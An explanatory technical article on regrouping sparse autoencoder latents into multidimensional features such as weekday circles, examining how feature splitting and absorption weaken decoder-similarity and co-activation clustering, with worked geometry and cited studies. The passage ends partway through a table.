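# Feature splitting and absorption as obstacles to regrouping sparse autoencoder latents

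## What is regrouping, and what do splitting and absorption mean?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is a *latent*, a hidden unit of the SAE that switches on for only some inputs. Ideally each latent would match one *feature*, a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic". Some features cannot be matched this way because the model stores them in two or more dimensions and a latent has only one. Several latents then share the feature, and researchers try to reassemble it after training by clustering the latents that seem to belong to it, which is called *regrouping*. Regrouping relies on the latents of one feature being measurably similar, and two known defects of SAEs, feature splitting and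 feature absorption, disturb that similarity.

### What an SAE computes

At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, the activation vector. A single entry seldom means anything by itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has neurons, so a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to its own neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding those directions.

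Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard version, which works in two steps. Take an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and an SAE with $n$ latents. The encoder computes one number for each latent $i$:

$$z_i = \max\bigl(0,\; e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\bigr)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of $d$ weights that belongs to latent $i$, $c_i$ is that latent's own offset, and $b$ is an offset that all the latents share. Taking the maximum with zero (a function known as ReLU) replaces every negative result with zero, so most latents stay off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are on, using a matrix $D$ with one column per latent:

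$$\hat{x} = D z + b$$

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up all the latent activations, so every active latent increases the loss. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Gao and colleagues favour a variant named TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input, setting the others to zero. The dictionary size $n$ usually far exceeds $d$. The same team trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

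Multiplying out the decoder shows why a latent has only one dimension. The reconstruction is a sum,

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the column of the decoder that belongs to latent $i$. That column is fixed once training ends. All that varies from one input to the next is the number $z_i$, which cannot be negative. So a latent can write more or less of its one direction, and it can never turn that direction.

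The loss also doesn't measure whether latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, but researchers would learn nothing from it about the model's structure. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the features.

### A feature that needs two dimensions

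Days of the week are the standard example. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends are as far apart as possible, although Monday follows Sunday. A circle puts them next to each other but needs two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in the activations of three openly available language models, GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. To test whether the models use the circles, they took prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and replaced the point on the circle for one day with the point for another. The scores that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B assigned to the possible answers shifted to match. In early layers the shift was almost as large as when they swapped the layer's entire activation. The experiment could not show much about GPT-2 small, which solves only 8 of the 49 problems.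 In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) reported curved, low-dimensional shapes in Llama 3.1-8B for days, ages, temperatures and colours.

Two dimensions alone do not make a feature multidimensional in the sense that matters here, since any two unrelated features also fill a plane. Engels and colleagues rule such cases out with a definition. They count a feature as *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift of its axes, it comes apart in either of these ways:

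- It is **separable**: it divides into two parts $a$ and $b$ that are statistically independent, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so that knowing one says nothing about the other. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place name. Both are present whenever the place is, and yet they can count as two features.
- It is a **mixture**: the inputs fall into two sets that do not overlap, and on one of the sets the feature needs fewer dimensions. Their example is "breed of dog", with a separate direction for each breed. A breed never shares its input with another breed, so each direction can stand alone.

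A multidimensional feature is one that no rotation and shift can reduce in either way. A circle is an example. A point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the two coordinates are far from independent, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. No straight line contains more than a very small part of the circle either.

Weekdays fit the definition a little less neatly. If they were seven exact points, they would technically be a mixture, because a line through any two of them would hold two sevenths of the data. But in Mistral 7B some phrases fall between the points, with "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. In practice, Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no definition with two graded scores.

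To see how an SAE, whose latents each have one direction, represents a circle, Engels and colleagues used artificial data with points spread evenly around one. An SAE with two latents had to use both on every point. An SAE with ten latents spread their directions around the circle and used only some of them on any one point. This second arrangement is called *tiling*, in which latents divide a continuous feature and each fires on one region of it. The sparsity penalty favours tiling because it keeps the number of active latents down. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows formally that when an SAE is limited to fewer active latents than the feature has dimensions, it must scatter the feature over many latents to reconstruct it accurately.

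### Regrouping as a graph

After training, the weekday feature exists only as scattered latents, and nothing in the SAE labels them as a set. Regrouping is an attempt to recover the feature by building a graph. Each latent is a node, and an edge joins two latents if they are similar enough. A cluster of well-connected nodes is a candidate feature.

Researchers mostly measure the similarity between latents in one of two ways. *Decoder similarity* is the cosine between two latents' decoder directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. *Co-activation* is how often two latents fire on the same input, compared with chance. The simplest procedure that Engels and colleagues describe builds a graph whose edges are decoder cosines, removes the edges below a threshold, and treats each set of latents that remains connected as a group. To see what a group represents,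 they switch off every latent outside it, run many inputs through the SAE, and look at the shape that the partial reconstructions form.

An idealised case makes the procedure concrete. Suppose that seven latents tile a flat weekday circle, one per day, with their directions evenly spaced. Neighbouring days are then about 51 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.62. Days two steps apart have a cosine of −0.22, and days three steps apart −0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, only neighbours keep their edges. That suffices, because Monday connects to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on around the ring, and the seven come out as one group even though most pairs in it point in quite different directions. (The real structure in GPT-2 is nearer to a cone than to a flat circle, so the real cosines should run higher.)

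The clusters depend heavily on the threshold. When Engels and colleagues varied it for Mistral 7B, a low value merged all the latents into one cluster, a high value left every latent in its own cluster, and the weekday group appeared only in between. At a workable threshold, clustering an SAE with 65,536 latents gave them roughly 2,700 groups of two or more. They inspected about 2,000 by hand, and the only clear finds were the circles for days and months. They could not tell whether Mistral 7B has few such features or whether their clustering missed most of them. Splitting and absorption are reasons to take the second possibility seriously.

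### Splitting and absorption

**Feature splitting** occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track the first letter of a word in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, they found two latents for "starts with L" instead of one. One fires on tokens with a lower-case "l" and the other on tokens with an upper-case "L". The pair predicts the letter markedly better than either latent alone, and Chanin and colleagues use that improvement as their sign of a split.

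They do not consider this a serious problem in itself, because both halves are easy to find and understand. That is true for someone who already knows to look for the letter L, but a clustering algorithm has to group the halves without that information, using only their similarity.

**Feature absorption** is harder to notice. In another of the Gemma Scope SAEs, one latent fires on most tokens that begin with "S", and anyone reading its examples would label it "starts with S". But on the token "short", a latent specific to that word fires instead. Its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction, so the information about the first letter still reaches the reconstruction. The two features form a hierarchy in which "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is the child, because the child is never active without the parent. Using one latent to represent both features incurs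 a smaller sparsity penalty than using a separate latent for each.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes splitting, which distributes a concept over several latents, from absorption, which leaves the concept's own latent silent on some of the inputs it should cover. Each latent produced by a split may still be a good detector of something narrower. Absorption leaves gaps in the general latent's firing pattern and adds a foreign component to the specific latent's direction, which distorts both co-activation and decoder similarity as signals for regrouping.

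### Three symptoms

When these defects reach the graph, they can show up in three ways.

One is the **fragmented group**, where the latents of a single feature land in several clusters. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a simple example of how this might start, in which a "punctuation marks" feature splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. A general latent could have linked the specific ones. Without it, they stay together only if they resemble one another directly.

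Another symptom is the **spurious singleton**, a latent that the clustering leaves alone even though it shares its feature with others. Singletons are often correct, since a one-dimensional feature may need only one latent. In the idealised weekday ring, suppose the "Monday" latent absorbs an unrelated parent, such as "starts with M", so that its decoder direction has an equal amount of each. Its cosine with "Tuesday" and with "Sunday" falls from 0.62 to 0.44. Both edges drop below the threshold, and Monday leaves the group. If the same happens to Thursday, the ring breaks into Tuesday–Wednesday and Friday–Saturday–Sunday, with Monday and Thursday as singletons. This example is made up, and Chanin and colleagues measured single latents, not clusters. In practice, a spurious singleton would be easy to overlook because it looks the same as a legitimate one.

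Last, **groups change as the dictionary grows**. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same small model. With 512 latents, one latent fired on all text in base64, a code that writes binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three fired on base64: one mainly on the letters, another mainly on the digits, and a third on strings that decode to ordinary text. Clustering the smaller dictionary therefore gives a singleton, while clustering the larger one gives a group of three, or fragments of it, though the underlying model is the same. Researchers cannot always match the two results by tracing each latent to its descendants, because Bricken and colleagues found the refinement to be "more complex than a tree", with latents merging as well as splitting from one size to the next. Using a small dictionary does not avoid the problem, because an SAE with fewer latents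 than there are features can lower its error by merging correlated features into one latent, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists as hedging. A merged latent may belong in two groups at once.

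## How are latents grouped, and what does each method assume?

Regrouping means training an SAE and then clustering its latents. An older signal-processing procedure follows the same order, and a theorem guarantees its result for certain kinds of data. The theorem does not cover SAEs, so researchers who cluster latents have to assume that the latents of one feature share something measurable, either the direction they write or the inputs they fire on.

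### The precedent in signal processing

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for unmixing signals. If four microphones each record a different blend of four voices, ICA searches for weighted sums of the recordings that are as statistically independent of one another as possible. Under the right conditions, each sum is one voice. ICA assumes that every source is one-dimensional, meaning a single number at each moment. *Multidimensional independent component analysis* (Cardoso, 1998) generalised the model to sources with several dimensions and discussed how to adapt standard ICA algorithms to them. This version, known as independent subspace analysis (ISA), still assumes that the sources are independent of one another, but allows the coordinates within a source to depend on each other in any way.

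To state the problem exactly, let $x$ be data with $D$ coordinates, whitened so that each coordinate has mean zero and variance one and no two are correlated. The task is to find an orthogonal matrix $W$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), compute $y = Wx$, and divide the $D$ entries of $y$ into $M$ blocks, one per source. The blocks should share as little mutual information as possible. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much some quantities reveal about each other, and it is zero if they are independent. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* splits this objective into two parts:

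$$I(y^1,\dots,y^M) = I(y_1,\dots,y_D) - \sum_{m=1}^{M} I(y^m_1,\dots,y^m_{d_m})$$

Here $y^m$ is block $m$ and $d_m$ is its size. The term $I(y_1,\dots,y_D)$ is the dependence among all the coordinates, which ordinary ICA minimises. The sum that follows measures the dependence inside each block, and it is subtracted, so more of it is better. One heuristic handles the two parts in order, first running ICA as if there were no blocks and then sorting the resulting coordinates into blocks.

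Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, proved that for some sources this heuristic is exact. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, which credits the original conjecture to the earlier work on multidimensional ICA, gives the theorem for blocks of different sizes. Let $W_{\mathrm{ICA}}$ be the orthogonal matrix that minimises the summed entropies of the separate coordinates. Then, under certain conditions, a solution to the subspace problem has the form

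$$W_{\mathrm{ISA}} = P\,W_{\mathrm{ICA}},$$

where $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the coordinates and does nothing else. After ICA has run, all that remains is to decide which coordinates belong together.

Szabó and colleagues list several sufficient conditions. One is that the sources are elliptically symmetric, meaning that their probability density is constant along ellipses or ellipsoids. Another is that the sources are two-dimensional and their distribution is unchanged by a 90-degree rotation. A uniform distribution on a circle satisfies both.

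When a four-dimensional space contains two independent circles, ICA returns four coordinates, two for each circle, in no particular order. There are three ways to pair them. Ordinary correlation cannot identify the right pairing because it is zero for every pair, but the correlation between squared coordinates can. A point on a whitened circle satisfies $y_1^2 + y_2^2 = 2$, so when one squared coordinate rises, the other falls by the same amount. Their correlation is therefore −1, while squared coordinates from different circles have a correlation of zero.

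Twelve equally common months, spaced 30 degrees apart, also pass the 90-degree test, because a quarter-turn moves each month onto another. Seven weekdays fail the test but may still be separable in practice, because the listed conditions are sufficient and nobody claims they are necessary.

### Where the theorem stops applying

In the theorem, the block sizes add up to $D$, so a two-dimensional source always gets exactly two coordinates, even if the researcher did not know its dimension beforehand. An SAE has no such constraint. Engels and colleagues gave their Mistral 7B dictionaries 65,536 latents, 16 times the number of dimensions in the activations. A circle in that space might get two latents or forty, depending on how common it is, how strong the sparsity penalty is and how large the dictionary is, so the number of latents in a cluster can't be used to check whether the cluster is correct.

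Under the theorem, each component also lies wholly inside one subspace, so reordering is enough. Absorption breaks this premise. The "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues found writes the direction for its own word plus part of "starts with S", so it belongs partly to two features, and reordering can't divide it between them.

ICA also requires the sources to be independent, but a parent and its child are dependent by definition. The SAE training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents, not independence. So ICA's guarantee does not apply to regrouping, even though regrouping follows the same two-step order.

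Clustering latents by decoder direction can still work on easy data. Engels and colleagues built a ten-dimensional dataset from two circles in planes at right angles, drawing each point from either circle with equal probability. They trained an SAE with 64 latents, and nearly every latent that stayed in use lay in one of the two planes. Clustering the decoder directions into two groups separated the planes exactly. The test was easy because the circles never appeared together and neither was a parent of the other, so a latent that mixed them would not have improved the SAE's performance. Engels and colleagues also made the test easier by setting the number of clusters to two.

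### Grouping by decoder direction

Engels and colleagues argue for this method in three steps, starting from the sparsity penalty.

1. Two latents are enough to span the plane of a circle, but both would then have to fire on nearly every input where the circle is active. If one of them could often stay off, much of the feature would lie along a line, and it would count as a mixture.
2. The sparsity penalty makes this arrangement expensive, so a large dictionary tends to tile the plane with many latents instead.
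3. Many directions in one plane have to lie close together. Their cosines are high, the edges between them survive the threshold, and the latents form one cluster.

The third step depends on how many latents there are. On a circle with a threshold of 0.5, six evenly spaced latents are just enough, because neighbours are 60 degrees apart and so have a cosine of 0.5. With five, the cosine between neighbours drops to 0.31 and all five become singletons. Features with more dimensions need more latents. Twelve latents spread evenly over a sphere, at the corners of an icosahedron, are about 63 degrees from their nearest neighbours, a cosine of 0.45, so a three-dimensional feature with twelve latents would be split into twelve singletons. Engels and colleagues state that the SAE has to be large enough for the argument to hold, but the required size depends on the feature, and one threshold for the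 whole dictionary cannot allow for that.

They also expect different clusters to span nearly perpendicular spaces because no pair of latents from different clusters has a cosine above the threshold, but this doesn't strictly follow. For example, three latents could lie in one plane at 0, 50 and 120 degrees. The first two have a cosine of 0.64, so they join the same cluster. The third has a cosine of 0.34 with its nearer neighbour, so it stays alone, although it lies in the plane that the other two span.

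A latent cannot take negative values, so a one-dimensional feature that takes both positive and negative values needs two latents pointing in opposite directions. Their cosine similarity is −1, so no positive threshold will group them.

#### GPT-2: a fixed number of clusters

Engels and colleagues applied spectral clustering to about 25,000 latents from an existing SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. This method uses the leading eigenvectors of the full pairwise similarity matrix to place strongly connected latents close together, then divides the latents into a number of clusters set by the researcher. The team chose 1,000 clusters and looked through roughly 500. They found circles among these for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century, which also did well on their two scores for irreducibility.

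The choice of 1,000 clusters is a strong assumption. When 25,000 latents are divided into 1,000 clusters, at most 999 latents can be left alone. If most features are one-dimensional, as SAE researchers generally suppose, then most latents that belong alone are grouped with unrelated or only loosely related ones. The method is therefore good for finding a conspicuous circle among the results, but poor for deciding whether a given latent has partners.

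#### Mistral 7B: a fixed similarity

Spectral clustering became difficult at 65,536 latents, where the table has more than two billion distinct pairs. For the SAE on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues therefore wrote a simpler algorithm:

1. Draw an edge from each latent to the two latents whose decoder directions are closest to its own.
2. Ignore the direction of the edges.
3. Delete every edge with a cosine below 0.5.
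4. Treat each connected component as a cluster.

The roughly 2,700 resulting clusters had between 2 and 1,000 latents each. Here a latent can stay alone, and only the edges limit a cluster's size.

The limit of two neighbours suits a ring, where each latent has one neighbour on either side. It could fail if the SAE learned near-copies of latents. If each weekday had three almost identical latents, for example, the two nearest neighbours of any "Monday" latent would be the other two, and the algorithm would return seven clusters of three with no edges between days. Engels and colleagues found that changing the number of neighbours had little effect on the weekday cluster, so this didn't happen there. They did not run the same check on other groups.

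In Mistral 7B, the weekday cluster also included a representation of "weekend", located between Saturday and Sunday. The month cluster included seasons, with "winter" between December and January. Clustering by decoder similarity grouped terms at two levels of generality because they occupied the same part of the space.

Engels and colleagues also found causal evidence that this cluster corresponds to something the model uses. They moved the model's activation from one day to another within the plane defined by the weekday cluster. On layer 8, the model then scored the substituted answer higher than the original by an average of 2.01 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities). The difference was 2.58 with a plane fitted directly to labelled weekday prompts. When they applied both layer-8 planes to layer 6, the plane from clustering still gave a difference of 2.32,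 while the fitted plane had almost no effect. This is good evidence for one group out of about 2,700, and people had already recognised that group by eye.

#### The threshold

The weekday cluster appears only at intermediate thresholds, between those that produce one giant cluster and those that leave every latent on its own. Engels and colleagues tested their threshold of 0.5 by repeating the Mistral clustering at other values and measuring how much the best-matching cluster overlapped with their original weekday cluster. They describe the usable range as "reasonably stable", which is reassuring about weekdays. But the test can't show whether the original cluster was complete, because if it had missed a weekday latent, a perfectly matching cluster would have missed it too. A threshold that is right for a densely covered ring may also be too high for the sphere with twelve latents.

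### Grouping by co-activation

The other method groups latents only by when they fire, not by their directions. Researchers first have to choose the span of text within which two latents count as firing together. Two latents that never fire on the same token may both fire in the same paragraph, so this choice can determine whether they look related.

Once there is a window, each pair of latents yields four counts. Let $m_{11}$ be the number of windows in which both fire, $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only the first or only the second fires, and $m_{00}$ the number in which neither does. **Jaccard similarity** is the share of windows with at least one of the latents that have both:

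$$J = \frac{m_{11}}{m_{11}+m_{10}+m_{01}}$$

The **phi coefficient** is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is zero when the latents coincide exactly as often as chance would predict:

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

**Normalised mutual information** measures how much the state of one latent reveals about the state of the other, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies:

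$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{H_1+H_2-H_{12}}{\sqrt{H_1H_2}}$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. If its possible states have probabilities $q_k$, its entropy is $-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$. Each latent either fires or doesn't fire, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two latents taken separately. $H_{12}$ is the entropy of the pair, which has four possible states, one for each count. If the latents fire independently, $H_{12}$ equals $H_1+H_2$ and the measure is zero.

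These measures can disagree sharply about the same pair. The following made-up cases each use 10,000 windows.

| Pair | First fires | Second fires | Both fire | Jaccard | Phi | Normalised MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, often together | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Common, together by chance | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare, never together | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.002 |
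| Common, never together | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Second only fires with first | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Jaccard gives the same score to a closely related rare pair and to two unrelated common latents because it doesn't correct for chance. Mutual information does, but it gives perfect avoidance the same score as perfect similarity. This matters less in practice because most latents are rare, and for rare latents all three measures score avoidance almost the same as independence. In the last row, the second latent fires only when the first does, as a child feature does with its parent. Phi is only 0.30 because the first latent fires ten times as often.

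All three are marginal measures: they consider two latents at a time and ignore the rest. If both latents tend to be active when a third is, they look directly related. Ising couplings are meant to remove such indirect links.

#### Language-model latents

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Geometry of Concepts* whether latents that fire together also have similar decoder directions. They ran 50,000 documents through an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Two latents counted as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They then applied spectral clustering to the co-occurrence scores, without using the decoder directions.

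With two clusters, the latents divided into one set for code and mathematics and another for English text. With three, the English set split mainly into one cluster for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. To compare these clusters with the geometry, Li and colleagues clustered the same latents by decoder cosine and measured how well the two groupings agreed. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-occurrence cluster from its decoder direction. Of the five co-occurrence measures, phi agreed best with the geometry on both tests, with results 954 and 74 standard deviations from those expected for random labels or random directions.

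Those numbers rule out coincidence, but with 16,000 latents even a modest relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. They also concern clusters of thousands of latents. Code latents differ from dialogue latents in both direction and firing pattern, but the two methods might still disagree on the seven latents of a weekday circle. Li and colleagues also found, at a finer scale, that latents with closer decoder directions tend to have higher phi coefficients, though the relationship is weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12.

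Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) formed smaller groups in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, to help predict what a language model would learn from a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. Feature splitting can make single latents too narrow for this, so they clustered the latents first. Their SAE, trained on a version of Llama-3.1-8B, had about 65,000 latents. They recorded whether each latent fired on each text sample, computed normalised mutual information for every pair of latents, and kept the top one percent of pairs as edges in a graph. The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into communities, sets of nodes with many edges inside and comparatively few leading out. After they removed communities with fewer than four latents, 814 remained.

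With 65,000 latents, keeping one percent of the possible edges leaves about 21 million, or more than 600 per latent on average. Engels and colleagues select only two neighbors for each latent. The Leiden algorithm can find structure in such a dense graph because it compares the edges inside a group with those that leave it, whereas taking connected components would probably merge nearly all the latents. The minimum group size also prevents a feature with only two or three latents, such as the three base64 latents found by Bricken and colleagues, from forming its own group.

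Bhalla and colleagues used the dataset to predict changes for the clusters, and these predictions closely matched the changes they measured after training, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. The clusters are therefore useful for describing behaviour. The match is weaker evidence that each cluster is one feature of the model, since a cluster of several related features could predict behaviour just as well.

#### A small dictionary with a visible collapse

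The clearest example of a threshold going wrong comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* by Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), who trained an SAE with only 384 latents on a model that plans a car's path from a camera image. They discarded latents that fired in fewer than 0.5 percent or more than 50 percent of about 106,000 driving scenes, which left 258. They then joined any two latents whose phi coefficient reached a threshold and treated each connected component with at least three members as a cluster.

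| Phi threshold | Cluster sizes | Latents in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 238 | 238 of 258 |
| 0.35 | 64, 36, 34, 27 | 161 of 258 |
| 0.40 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 | 128 of 258 |

At a threshold of 0.20, almost everything merged because of chaining. If A is linked to B, and B to C, then all three share a component even when A and C never fire together. Chaining connects Monday to Thursday in the idealised weekday ring, but here it connected different kinds of driving. At 0.35, Gagvani and colleagues got four clusters interpretable as slow straight driving, left turns, fast straight driving and right turns. These four survived at 0.40 with some losses.

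Their usual quality check did not reveal the collapse. For each cluster, they took the 50 scenes that activated it most and calculated the percentage that shared the same intended route. The giant cluster scored 100 percent because its top scenes all happened to involve driving straight. They rejected the cluster because it mixed distinct driving modes. A researcher who looked only at a cluster's strongest examples could easily miss such a mixture.

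As a further check, they clustered the latents by greedy modularity maximisation, which compares the number of edges inside each group with the number expected by chance and needs no correlation threshold. It gave 94.3 percent of the latents the same label, which suggests the four groups do not depend much on the choice of algorithm. However, both algorithms use the same co-activation data, so both miss whatever that data leaves out.

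### What each method takes for granted

Decoder clustering assumes that latents of the same feature have similar decoder directions, or at least that a chain of similar directions connects them. It also assumes that latents with similar directions belong to the same feature. Co-activation clustering assumes that latents belong to the same feature if and only if they fire together.

Tiling weakens the assumption that latents for the same feature fire together. Latents tile a circle so that only a few have to fire at once, so latents on opposite sides should almost never fire on the same token. Only neighbours whose regions overlap can be connected by edges. The self-driving clusters may be an example. Gagvani and colleagues interpret speed as a continuous factor that their clustering recovered, but it appears in two separate clusters, one slow and one fast. A car cannot be both slow and fast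 in the same scene, so the latents for the two extremes should not fire together. If the planner does represent speed as one feature, clustering by co-activation has split it in two.

A wider window would help group weekdays, because a passage that mentions Monday may well mention Tuesday, but it would also link Monday to "meeting" and "deadline". Some distinct features are always present together, such as the latitude and longitude of a place name. Their latents could activate on many of the same inputs, and clustering by co-activation might then merge them.

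Engels and colleagues suggest giving each edge the larger of its cosine and Jaccard similarities, and they expect a large improvement. Neighbouring weekday latents that rarely fire on the same token could then stay connected through their cosine similarity, and opposite latents that often fire on the same inputs could stay connected through their Jaccard similarity. However, if the threshold is fixed and the groups are connected components, taking the larger value can only add edges, so it can rejoin a fragmented group but cannot separate latents that either measure has already merged by mistake.

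## How does splitting change the signals used for grouping?

Splitting makes decoder similarity a stronger signal for grouping and co-activation a weaker one. When a circular feature is split among more latents, neighbouring decoder directions move closer together, but each latent fires on a smaller arc and so fires less often with the others. Decoder similarity can therefore fail to group the latents of a lightly split feature, while co-activation can fail to group those of a heavily split one.

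### Why training favours narrow latents

The sparsity penalty adds up the latent activations, so the penalty for representing a circle can be calculated from geometry. Suppose the circle has radius 1, the decoder directions have length 1, and the reconstruction is perfect. Two latents cannot reach every point from the centre because neither can take a negative value, so the decoder's shared offset has to move the starting point outside the circle, as it did in the two-latent SAE that Engels and colleagues trained. If the two directions are at right angles, the activations at angle $\theta$ are $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$, which add up to 2 on average. Any other angle between the directions gives a higher average.

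With three or more evenly spaced latents, the offset can be zero. The two latents on either side of a point can rebuild it, and with $m$ latents the average sum of their activations is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/m)}{\pi/m}.$$

The penalty is 1.27 for four latents, 1.07 for seven and 1.03 for ten, and it never falls below 1. Ten latents therefore have about half the penalty of two, and both reconstruct the circle perfectly. The ten-latent SAE of Engels and colleagues is consistent with this, since its offset shrank to almost zero. They also point out that a circle has no natural set of directions. Rotating all ten latents by the same angle changes neither the penalty nor the reconstruction, so two SAEs trained on the same circle may divide it in different places.

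The penalty falls mostly over the first few latents added, and going from 10 latents to 24 lowers it by less than 3 percent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle and found that finer tiling kept reducing the loss slightly. The circle could hold dozens of latents before the loss levelled off.

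In a counterexample from the same work, the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2. The SAEs did not tile the shape, and the loss levelled off early. A likely reason is that a ReLU encoder can restrict a latent to a narrow range of directions only by subtracting a fixed amount from its input. A latent that fires within 20 degrees of its direction at radius 1 fires within 62 degrees at radius 2, and doesn't fire at all at radius 0.5. A TopK SAE is less affected, because scaling an input up or down mostly leaves the same latents most active. Real features may well vary in radius too, as the cone-like weekday structure in GPT-2 does. Michaud and colleagues say that if such geometry is realistic, tiling may not be a serious problem for large SAEs.

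#### How many latents a feature gets

Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing a fixed number of latents among features. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ and its loss with $n_i$ latents is $L_i(n_i)$, the best division minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i).$$

They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces, and they acknowledge that absorption violates these assumptions. For a circle with $n$ latents, the penalty given by the formula above exceeds its minimum by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$. The best division therefore gives each circle latents in proportion to the cube root of its frequency. If a common circle gets twelve latents, one eight times rarer gets six, and one 27 times rarer gets four.

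Neighbouring latents have a decoder cosine of 0.87 on the common circle, 0.5 on the rarer one and 0 on the rarest. Clustering decoders with a single threshold of 0.5 keeps the first circle together, barely keeps the second together, and splits the third into four singletons. At least in this idealised case, rare features are the most likely to produce spurious singletons.

The opposite extreme is also possible in theory. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which one common feature kept gaining slowly from every extra latent, while every other feature needed only one. The SAE found only 3 million features because nearly all the remaining latents went to the common feature. They do not claim that real SAEs behave this way, because they don't know how often real features occur or what shapes they have.

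### Splitting helps decoder clustering, within limits

On a flat circle with $m$ evenly spaced latents, neighbours have a cosine of $\cos(360^\circ/m)$, so a threshold of 0.5 separates five latents but groups seven. With sixteen latents, the cosine is 0.92, and they would stay grouped at almost any threshold in use. Decoder clustering therefore needs some splitting to work. If an SAE represented the circle with just two perpendicular latents, their cosine would be 0 and clustering would not group them.

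The 64-latent experiment by Engels and colleagues is among the easier cases in this range. If all 64 latents had stayed in use and divided equally between the two circles, neighbouring latents on the same circle would have had a cosine of 0.98, and latents on different circles a cosine of zero. Almost any clustering algorithm could separate groups that far apart.

The arithmetic assumes that the latents lie in the plane of the circle, but real latents need not. A latent that fires only for Monday can also write other information the model represents about Monday, such as its spelling. If half of each latent's squared length lies along a direction of its own, the cosine between any two latents halves. Neighbours then have a cosine of 0.31 in a ring of seven latents and only 0.46 in a ring of sixteen, so at a threshold of 0.5 no latent in either ring is grouped with another. Splitting allows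 this because a latent that fires on a single word can carry anything specific to that word.

Michaud and colleagues expect nearest-neighbour cosines close to 1 wherever many latents share a feature with few dimensions. They compared these cosines in SAEs for language and vision models and found some differences, but this did not settle how much real SAEs tile. Bhalla and colleagues, who study concept manifolds (the curved shapes that some features form), are more sceptical of decoder similarity, arguing that latents covering adjacent regions of a feature need not have similar directions.

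### Splitting weakens co-activation

Now suppose that the $m$ latents on a circle never overlap, so that exactly one fires whenever the feature is active. Let $p$ be the probability that a given latent fires on a token. If two latents were independent, both would fire on a fraction $p^2$ of tokens. In fact they never do, so their phi coefficient is

$$\phi = \frac{0-p^2}{p(1-p)} = -\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

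If the feature is active on 1 percent of tokens and has ten latents, then $p$ is 0.001 and phi is about −0.001. Among the tokens where the feature is active, each latent fires a tenth of the time, so phi is −1/9. The table below compares both values with the decoder cosine.

| Latents on the circle | Cosine of neighbours | Groups at a cosine threshold of 0.5 | Phi over all tokens | Phi where the feature is active |
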